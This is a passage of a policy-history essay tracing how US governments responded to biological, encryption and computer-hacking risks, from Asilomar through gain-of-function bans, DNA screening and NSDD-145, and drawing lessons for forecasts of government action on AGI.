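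The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and still do. NIH (2026) describes them as a "term and condition of award". In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. Nobody fell ill from recombinant DNA, so NIH relaxed the rules within a few years. By 1977 Berg himself was unsure about the moratorium. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, he told an interviewer that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

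The Asilomar conference left out deliberate misuse, and the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) deals with hazards that researchers might create by accident. A month after the meeting, the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. It bans biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped to sponsor the treaty, was secretly building a large weapons programme that drew on the new genetics. The American public learned most of the details from defectors in the 1990s.

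### Plague by post, and a novel

On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Investigators found that the cult had also tried to spread two biological agents, anthrax and botulinum toxin. Those attacks failed, even though Aum had plenty of money and some trained scientists.

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from a supplier in Maryland, using the letterhead of a laboratory he had invented. Under American law at the time, owning plague bacteria was a crime only if prosecutors could show that the owner meant to use them as a weapon, so they charged Harris with fraud.

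Congress closed part of this gap in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which President Clinton signed on 24 April 1996, 401 days after the Tokyo attack. The bill gained its momentum from the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, which killed 168 people and did not involve a biological agent. One provision required the health department to list the most dangerous microbes and toxins, known as select agents, and to control their transfer. Under rules issued in October 1996, laboratories had to register before shipping or receiving a select agent, but a laboratory that already held one and never shipped it did not have to report it.

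The next push came from a novel, Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event*, published in late 1997, in which a lone scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. Clinton read it and asked officials whether such an attack was possible. He heard from outside scientists at the White House on 10 April 1998, and on 22 May he announced two directives, one of which created a national coordinator for counter-terrorism. In June he asked Congress for $294 million more, partly to stockpile medicines for civilians.

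The novel's influence is easy to overstate, because officials had worked on the problem since the Tokyo subway attack and Iraq had admitted in 1995 to having made anthrax weapons. The book got the president's attention when his staff already had proposals, which fits Kingdon's account. Birkland's narrower definition of a focusing event excludes a president's private reading.

### Five deaths and several billion dollars

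In September and October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and to two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The spores contaminated post offices and closed a Senate office building for three months.

The Bioterrorism Act became law on 12 June 2002, 250 days after the first death from the anthrax letters. It extended the select agent rules to anyone who possessed a listed agent. Laboratories had to register what they held, staff needed FBI clearance, and anyone who kept a listed agent without registering could go to prison. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly $600 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $4 billion in fiscal year 2002. In July 2004 Project BioShield set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs that had no other buyer.

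The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later judged that the scientific evidence alone could not prove his guilt. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider. The government responded to the attacks by paying for many more laboratories that handle anthrax, which gave more people access to it.

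The government also set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004. An academy committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink had just recommended that experts review seven classes of experiment, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective. The board could advise on such work but could not forbid an experiment or stop a journal from publishing the results.

### Two papers on bird flu

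By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it. It rarely spread between people, and some virologists thought it could never do so easily. Two NIH-funded teams tested this in ferrets, which catch and spread influenza much as people do.

Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam genetically altered the H5N1 bird flu virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret. After ten rounds it could spread through the air to animals in neighbouring cages. The airborne viruses had five changes in common, a small number for a virus that mutates quickly. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, working in Wisconsin and Tokyo, put a modified H5N1 surface protein on the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic, and the hybrid also spread through the air. No ferret died from catching either virus through the air, although Fouchier's could kill when the team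 put large doses directly into the animals' windpipes.

Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the government sent both manuscripts to the NSABB. In December the board unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. This was the first time it had asked for a redaction. The journals were willing to do so if the government found a way to give public health scientists the full text. In January 2012 the leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year.

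Supporters of full publication argued that countries with outbreaks needed the list of mutations to know which samples to worry about. They also argued that too many people had already seen the manuscripts for redaction to work. Opponents replied that the benefit was speculative because surveillance was too patchy for countries to use the list, and that a malicious reader needed only one copy to misuse it.

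The board reversed itself on 30 March 2012. It backed publication of Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made clearer that the airborne virus had not killed ferrets, and officials had found no lawful and workable way to share a restricted version. The day before the vote, the government had issued a new policy requiring agencies to review such research. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publication, later complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

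The Dutch government went further than the United States and told Fouchier that sending the paper to *Science* was an export of sensitive technology that needed a licence. He applied under protest and received one within days. The licence requirement was the only legal compulsion in the dispute, and it came from an export law that was not written with journal articles in mind.

By then the critics' main concern had shifted from terrorists using published research to pathogens escaping from laboratories. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax. In July NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 17 October, 120 days after the CDC's disclosure, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, known as gain-of-function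 research. Neither accident involved such research, but they showed that even the best American laboratories made mistakes, which was still in dispute after three years of argument about influenza experiments on ferrets.

The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework requiring a panel to review proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before NIH could fund them. The panel reviewed three projects in its first few years.

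### From review to a ban

Covid-19 changed the politics of gain-of-function research, although scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree over whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory in Wuhan. The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy for this research that merged separate reviews and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

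On 5 May 2025, one day before that policy was due to begin, President Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). He told agencies to suspend federally funded research dangerous in this sense, and to stop funding it in China and countries with weak oversight. He also gave his science office 90 days to replace the rules on buying synthetic DNA, 120 days to replace the Biden policy, and 180 days to produce a strategy for privately funded research, with draft legislation if existing law was inadequate.

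NIH issued its first notice carrying out the order two days later. The replacement policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. It bars agencies from funding work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, widening the range of species it infects, defeating a vaccine, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Work that might lead to one of these outcomes goes to a single independent review body. Researchers must attest to the status of their projects in writing. After a breach, an institution can lose its current funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

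In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such research, reads it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) as barring experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and traces most of the seven categories to the Fink committee. If he is right, the list took more than twenty years to go from a recommendation to a ban. Microbiologists object to the ban's breadth, and their professional society, the ASM, is quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* as warning that it will weaken the response to future outbreaks. The policy exempts essential vaccines and drugs, but an experiment that shows how a virus escapes a vaccine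 is often a step towards a better one, so much depends on which experiments the review body decides are exempt.

The ban covers only federally funded research. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new statute, and until then it only encourages privately funded laboratories to do the same. Computer modelling also remains legal unless it involves a country or institution on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration warned in July 2025 that AI could help malicious people make pathogens. For now, the administration has chosen to have a group of agencies monitor that risk.

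Rules on synthetic DNA took longer still. Companies make DNA to order and post it to customers, and in 2002 researchers in New York used such DNA to build a working poliovirus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps, beginning with software that firms could use voluntarily to check orders. The White House made screening binding on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who spends federal life-science money must buy from certified suppliers, which check each customer and every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). Desktop DNA printers must refuse jobs that an approved screener has not authorised. The policy takes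 full effect in October 2027.

Private buyers can still buy elsewhere. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, includes other complaints. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves a gap, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points to the machines already in laboratories, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the responsible standards institute will get the money to do the work.

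Unusually, the industry wants to be regulated. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that honest firms lose orders to those that skip the checks. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined DNA makers in an open letter asking for a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes the policy's momentum to this support, bipartisan agreement and several incidents, but warns that an industry that helps write its own rules may capture the regulator. Bills are before both houses of Congress.

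| Signal | Response | Interval | Whom the response bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg letter, July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 698 days | Institutions with NIH grants |
| Tokyo attack, March 1995 | Antiterrorism Act, April 1996 | 401 days | Laboratories that ship or receive select agents |
| *The Cobra Event*, late 1997 | Clinton's directives, May 1998 | about 6 months | Federal agencies |
| First anthrax death, October 2001 | Bioterrorism Act, June 2002 | 250 days | Anyone holding select agents |
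| First anthrax death, October 2001 | Project BioShield, July 2004 | 1,020 days | Nobody (it provided money) |
| Fouchier's talk, September 2011 | Funding pause, October 2014 | about 37 months | Researchers with federal grants |
| CDC accident disclosed, June 2014 | Funding pause, October 2014 | 120 days | Researchers with federal grants |
| Pandemic declared, March 2020 | Trump's order, May 2025 | about 5 years | Researchers with federal grants |
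| Synthetic poliovirus, July 2002 | DNA screening policy, November 2026 | over 24 years | Buyers with federal life-science grants |

### Small attacks and large risks

The anthrax letters killed five people but led to far more spending than the risk of an escaped pandemic virus, which might kill millions. They also led to the only rules that carried a possible prison sentence.

Part of the explanation is that scientists disagreed about the size of the larger risk. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. At the lower probability, and assuming a pandemic would kill ten million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths per laboratory per year, or 200 times that of the letters. Fouchier replied that his laboratory would start a pandemic less than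 once in 33 billion years. The estimates differed by a factor of more than three million, and an official without training in virology had no good way to choose between them.

The anthrax letters were an actual attack, so nobody had to estimate the danger, and some of the targets were senators. The government could also respond by spending money. It could expand Clinton's existing stockpile, drug companies and universities welcomed contracts, and hardly anyone loses when the government buys vaccine. Reducing the risk from research, by contrast, means taking work away from scientists, who will object. The letters also followed the worst terrorist attack in American history, without which Congress might have done much less. Covid-19 suggests that a high death toll is not enough to make Congress act. It killed over a million Americans, yet Congress never funded most of the $65 billion plan that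 the White House proposed in 2021 to prevent the next pandemic.

The government responded to research scares with panels largely because it was already paying for the research. An agency can add a condition to a grant without asking Congress, and a panel lets it respond without deciding whether the work should be done at all. The people qualified to sit on such panels mostly came from the same field as the people they reviewed. The value and danger of these experiments vary so much that there is a fair argument for having a panel review them case by case, but that argument is a weaker defense of a panel that looked at three projects in several years.

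### Biologists and AI companies

Biology is in several respects a closer precedent for AI than nuclear weapons are. The same knowledge can be used for medicine and for weapons, and it is spread across published papers and thousands of trained people, so no government can control it as the Atomic Energy Commission controlled plutonium. Officials also depend on experts who have a stake in what is decided. The two fields now overlap, since frontier labs test whether their models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

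Asilomar is a weaker guide to frontier AI than its fame suggests. Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of experiments, whereas a frontier lab that pauses may lose customers and investors to a rival that continues. The difficulty of laboratory work also helped limit the misuse of biology. Aum Shinrikyo's failure showed that written instructions and money are not enough to turn a pathogen into a weapon, but anyone with the right chips can run a copied AI model.

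Frontier AI is easier to supervise than biotechnology in one respect, because the most capable models are trained by a handful of companies known to officials, whereas no agency can list all the laboratories able to modify a virus. But American biosecurity policy has relied on grants for fifty years, and frontier AI companies do not depend on them. In May 2025 the federal government could begin halting experiments within days because it was paying for them. To stop an AI company from training or releasing a model, it would need a contract the company wanted to keep, a new statute, or an existing law it could stretch to cover the case, as the Dutch government did with Fouchier's paper.

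## Encryption and computer hacking, 1976 to 2000

In the late 1970s the US government tried to restrain university research on encryption through grants, a proposed statute and laws meant for other purposes. Most of the pressure came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code agency. In the 1980s Congress moved part of the NSA's authority over computer security to what is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The NSA now sets the classified threshold at which Executive Order 14409 covers an AI model, and NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models.

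### The NSA and the professors

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. They agree openly on two numbers, say 23 and 5. One picks a secret number, 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The other picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends the remainder, 19. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which is the key. An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 19 has to work backwards to the secret powers, and with numbers hundreds of digits long nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer.

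The NSA regarded this technique as classified, although it accepted that the inventors had used no classified material, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who drew on interviews and a declassified NSA history. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published the work, warning that such articles might break arms export law. Reporters at *Science* found that Meyer worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied trying to suppress the research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

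Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. Hellman recalled the lawyer adding that the university would defend him but could not go to jail for him. In October Hellman presented his students' papers himself, because a tenured professor could better endure a long court case, and nobody prosecuted him. The Patent Office ordered George Davida, of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. It gave a similar order to three Seattle engineers who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. It withdrew both orders in 1978 after public protests.

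Inman first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which had made nuclear weapons data secret from the moment it was created. Congress wanted fewer restrictions on trade, and President Carter's officials wanted less Pentagon control, so the bill did not pass. Diffie and Landau (2002) call the attempt "a dramatic failure". Inman then settled for a voluntary system, which a committee of academics and the NSA's general counsel recommended in 1981. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals, and could ignore its objections. The agency objected to two of the first 46 or so papers, and resolved both cases with the authors. Wallerstein doubted that the system would suit other sciences, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than a hundred papers a year. The system lasted about a decade, until there were too many uses for encryption.

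The NSA had more success with technical standards. In the 1970s, when the government was adopting a standard cipher for banks and other businesses, the agency pressed IBM, which had designed the cipher, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made trying every key 256 times faster. In 1998 privacy campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

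Inman later said he had wanted encryption strong enough to stop a company's competitors but not a determined government. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign countries had adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared, and that he would now care more about how quickly businesses could get good protection. The NSA was right that the knowledge would spread, but it expected this to hurt American intelligence sooner than it did.

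### Code as a munition

Until the end of 1996, American law classed most encryption software with weapons, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In 1994 the department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook containing printed code, but not of a disk with the same code. For most of the 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 idle computers.

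Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, submitted an encryption program called Snuffle to the State Department in June 1992 (The IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). Officials told him it was a munition, so he needed a licence to publish it abroad. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (U.S. District Court, N.D. California, 1996), Judge Marilyn Patel held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning it let officials block speech in advance. President Clinton moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department that winter, and Bernstein challenged the new rules too.

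A federal appeals court agreed with him by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is expression protected by the First Amendment, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy*. The dissenting judge considered code mainly a tool for operating computers. One judge in the majority saw merit in that view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case, as Internet Library reports. The court withdrew the ruling in September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government issued new export rules before that panel could decide, so the appeals court never finally established the principle for which *Bernstein* is famous. In April 2000 a different appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but left open whether national security could still justify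 the controls.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review. It also let anyone post encryption source code online after notifying the government. The *Bernstein* ruling gave officials a reason to hurry, but business pressure probably mattered more. Foreign firms were selling strong encryption to customers whom American firms could not supply, and more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

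### A film and a draft directive

Willis Ware, an engineer at the Rand Corporation, warned in 1967 that a network is only as secure as its weakest part. The military kept secret data on networks that also held unprotected data, so an intruder who reached the unprotected data could reach the secret data too. BRG's *Nervous System* recounts that Ware later reassured the two screenwriters of *WarGames* that their plot was realistic. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and nearly starts a war.

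President Reagan watched the film *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later he described the plot to a White House meeting and asked whether it could really happen. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think", as quoted in the New York Times' *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016).

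On 17 September 1984, 467 days after asking the question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). An early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), casts doubt on the many accounts that treat the directive simply as a result of the film. According to a CIA routing sheet attached to the draft, a White House staff member had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. At its first meeting, on 29 August 1983, the group received a draft that the NSA had already prepared. The draft extended the policy to computers, and the CIA officer who filled in the sheet called the NSA's proposed role controversial.

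Reagan's question may have prompted that meeting, which came 82 days later, but the routing sheet does not mention it. News coverage that August of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into computers, including one at Los Alamos, may also have contributed. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes an internal NSA memo, obtained by a privacy group, claiming that the agency "engineered" the directive. This looks like what Kingdon calls a policy window, with the NSA as the advocate that had a solution ready.

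### Who should write the standards?

The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), known as NSDD-145, made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of government computers and telecommunications. He could review and approve all security standards for them. His authority covered both classified information and "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security, but he could not inspect another department's systems without its consent.

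There was a good case for giving the NSA this job. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step. The NSA also had far more expertise than the National Bureau of Standards (later renamed NIST), the civilian body that had been writing computer standards.

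Opposition grew after John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, issued a policy in October 1986 that defined sensitive information to include economic, financial, industrial and agricultural data. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the Bureau of Standards, testified that the definition covered any data worth paying for. Companies that sold access to databases feared the government would restrict what they could offer. Banks were angry that the NSA planned to stop certifying the 56-bit cipher they used for transfers. Representative Dan Glickman objected that the White House could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a rule a national security directive. These arguments appear in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987).

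Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987 while negotiating with Congress. The Computer Security Act, which became law on 8 January 1988, made the Bureau of Standards responsible for protecting sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers and left classified systems to the NSA. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it judged them suitable. General William Odom, then the NSA's director, had argued that this would duplicate work.

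The record only partly supports a lesson people draw from this episode, that giving an intelligence agency a civilian role provokes a fight over who should hold it. Kammer testified that his bureau and the NSA had worked well together under NSDD-145. The NSA's assignment worried some members of Congress from the start, but businesses joined the fight when Poindexter's policy and the agency's decision about the cipher threatened their work. Poindexter had also resigned over the Iran-Contra affair by the time of the 1987 hearings, which probably hurt his policy.

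The civilian agency still depended on the NSA after winning the fight, because a statute can reassign a responsibility without moving the experts. Kammer had admitted that the NSA had skills his bureau was unlikely to acquire. In 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum on working together, and The IT Law Wiki reports that observers thought it gave the NSA much more authority than Congress had intended. In 1991 NIST proposed a digital signature standard that the NSA had designed.

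### Eligible Receiver

In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff held an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. An NSA team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, who wanted to force the United States to change its policies towards those countries. The team used ordinary equipment and hacking tools that anyone could find on the internet. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, uses documents that stayed secret for about two decades to describe what followed.

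The attackers began with the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities, where they found weaknesses but only simulated the damage. They then actually broke into military computers, first at US Pacific Command and then at the Pentagon, and seriously disrupted commanders' ability to give orders and see what was happening. One of the team's leaders said that the defenders were "on the run" by the third day and that the attackers had used only about 30 per cent of what they had.

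A third part of the exercise involved physical attacks. Players acting as North Korean special forces hijacked a ship at sea, and the scenario included hostages at satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii. Defenders from several agencies had to advise on a response to all of this at once. A Marine Corps general later reported that it was hard to tell a crime from a foreign attack, which made it hard to decide whether the police or the military should respond.

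### Two intrusions and the first standing bodies

That problem arose in earnest in February 1998, as American forces prepared for possible strikes on Iraq. Intruders broke into military computers in an incident investigators named Solar Sunrise. Some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old in Israel who had coached them.

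Investigators found a more serious campaign the same year and named it Moonlight Maze. Since at least 1996, someone had been copying large amounts of unclassified technical material from computers at the Pentagon, NASA, the Energy Department and universities. Investigators traced the intrusions to Russia, which denied involvement. The public did not learn of the campaign until 1999, so any effect it had on policy before then came through officials who knew about it.

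On 22 May 1998 Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), the companion to the counter-terrorism directive he announced that day. It paired each essential industry with a federal department, such as banks with the Treasury, and asked companies to share information about attacks voluntarily. It also gave a new FBI centre a national role in investigating and warning of attacks. In December the Defense Department set up its first joint command for defending its networks, a task force that reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. After several changes of name and structure, the task force became part of US Cyber Command.

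| Signal | Response | Interval | Who gained authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's paper, November 1976 | Voluntary review of papers, 1981 | over 4 years | The NSA, as an adviser only |
| Reagan's question, June 1983 | NSDD-145, September 1984 | 467 days | The NSA |
| NSDD-145, September 1984 | Computer Security Act, January 1988 | 1,208 days | The National Bureau of Standards |
| Eligible Receiver, June 1997 | PDD-63, May 1998 | about 11 months | The FBI and civilian departments |
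| Eligible Receiver, June 1997 | Military task force, December 1998 | about 18 months | The Defense Department |
| Solar Sunrise, February 1998 | Military task force, December 1998 | about 10 months | The Defense Department |

### Why the exercise worked when reports had not

Officials had received written warnings for thirty years before Eligible Receiver, from Ware's paper to the GAO's surveys. Some of those warnings were based on staged attacks. By 1996 Defense Department testers had attacked about 38,000 of the department's own computers and broken into 65 per cent of them. Staff noticed roughly one in 25 of the successful intrusions. The GAO published these figures, but no joint command followed, so a demonstration on the government's own networks was not enough by itself to bring one about.

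Earlier tests produced statistics about computers, which managers could address by ordering repairs. The Eligible Receiver exercise put commanders and officials through several days of a crisis in which they had to decide who should respond, and they found that nobody had clear authority. A new command was an obvious remedy. The exercise also used publicly available tools, so nobody could dismiss the result as something only the NSA could do.

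The exercise deserves less credit for PDD-63 than for the task force. Clinton appointed a commission on protecting essential industries in July 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing, and PDD-63 grew out of its report. The commission's staff were already at work when they heard about the exercise. Martelle writes that the exercise led to the task force, but also that Solar Sunrise, a few months later, showed the same weakness in how the military responded. Because both events came before the decision to create the task force, we cannot tell whether the exercise alone would have been enough.

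It did not lead the military to secure its computers quickly. Eight months later, the teenagers behind Solar Sunrise got in through a known flaw in a common operating system, even though a fix was already available.

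## Forecasts and first steps on AI, 2017 to 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. From 2017, some people who expected AGI tried to predict what would make governments take it seriously and how they would respond. The US government took its first steps in the same period, starting with computer chips.

### A room filling with smoke

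In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reacted. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Only 10 per cent of students seated with two actors who pretended not to care reacted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to explain why people might ignore signs of AGI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of AI escaping human control. He thought the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort on a false alarm. When a fire alarm sounds, people can leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. An alarm has this effect even though it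 is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false.

He expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but none that would be generally accepted as a warning. One reason was that even the people closest to a technology misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he built a reactor in 1942. The other reason was that sceptics can always dismiss an achievement by saying the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

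Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called AGI distant had thought it through. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. In a 2017 survey he cited, researchers' answers depended on how the question was worded. They gave a median of 121 years until machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, but 44 years when asked about every task.

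He wrote for researchers deciding when to start safety work and made no forecast about governments. His argument extends easily to ministers, who also risk looking foolish if they act early. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people must either act without an alarm or act too late to help much.

One reader replied that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. A government could prepare in a similar way by choosing an AI milestone in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and deciding what to do when it is reached. Governments also usually need less agreement before acting than Yudkowsky assumed. Roosevelt approved work on the atomic bomb while many physicists still doubted it would work, and a government can take a first step on AI without agreeing that AGI is near.

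### The Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published the best-known forecast of government action in June 2024. *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness*, predicts some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He based this on the US response to Covid-19. In late February 2020 he had watched officials dismiss the epidemic, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of national income.

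Aschenbrenner expected the alarm over AI to build in a similar way. By 2025 or 2026, models would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and earn large technology companies over $100 billion a year. Scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that AGI was close. At some point there would be a frightening demonstration, perhaps of a model helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems by itself. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside American labs would probably be a major factor too. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

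He predicted that around 2026 or 2027 the US government would start considering whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Congress would then spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would not need to own the merged lab, and their relationship might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing. He argued for state control mainly because no private company could withstand a determined Chinese espionage effort and no chief executive should command the most powerful weapon in the world.

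Roosevelt's advisers needed more than scientists' belief that a bomb was possible before they backed the Manhattan Project. They acted after the MAUD report, written by scientists they trusted, gave them a weight, a cost and a date for the bomb. Aschenbrenner wrote that the project got under way once most scientists believed a bomb was possible, which makes a similar project for AGI seem more automatic than it would be. Even if every expert agreed that AGI was near, a president might still have nothing specific to approve.

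Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that AGI by 2027 depended on several leaps of faith, including the assumptions that models could reason and that researchers would stop them making things up. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the forecast. Later models have made much of Kannegieter's technical evidence out of date, including results from a set of puzzles on which the best system then scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84. His political objection has held up better. He argued that leaders who believe a contest is existential and will be over in three years can justify almost anything, and gave the red scares and the Vietnam War as examples. *Against Aschenbrenner* uses securitization theory to make a related criticism, treating the forecast as an attempt to put national security ahead of other ways of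 handling the danger, such as a pause.

### Control without ownership

Other forecasters agreed in 2024 that AGI would become a security matter but doubted that the government would take over the labs. They called their alternative soft nationalization, in which a government gradually gains control of private labs without owning them. The government might first require labs to report large training runs and check who their customers are. Later it could station officials inside them, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants, or require a licence to train a model. In a crisis it might appoint some of their directors.

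This forecast rested on the expense and risks of a full takeover. Frontier AI had drawn more than $1 trillion in private funding, and several labs belonged to some of the largest companies in the world. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, was worth about $3 trillion. Shareholders would sue, and officials would worry about ending the competition that had put American companies ahead. The government mainly wanted control over particular uses, such as hacking and weapons, and it could get that without buying any companies.

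A sufficiently frightened government might find a way around the lawsuits, but fear on that scale would probably take years to build, and milder controls would come first. If those worked, the government might never need to go further. Soft nationalization is therefore more plausible than a sudden takeover, though the prediction is also harder to disprove because almost any new rule counts as a step towards it.

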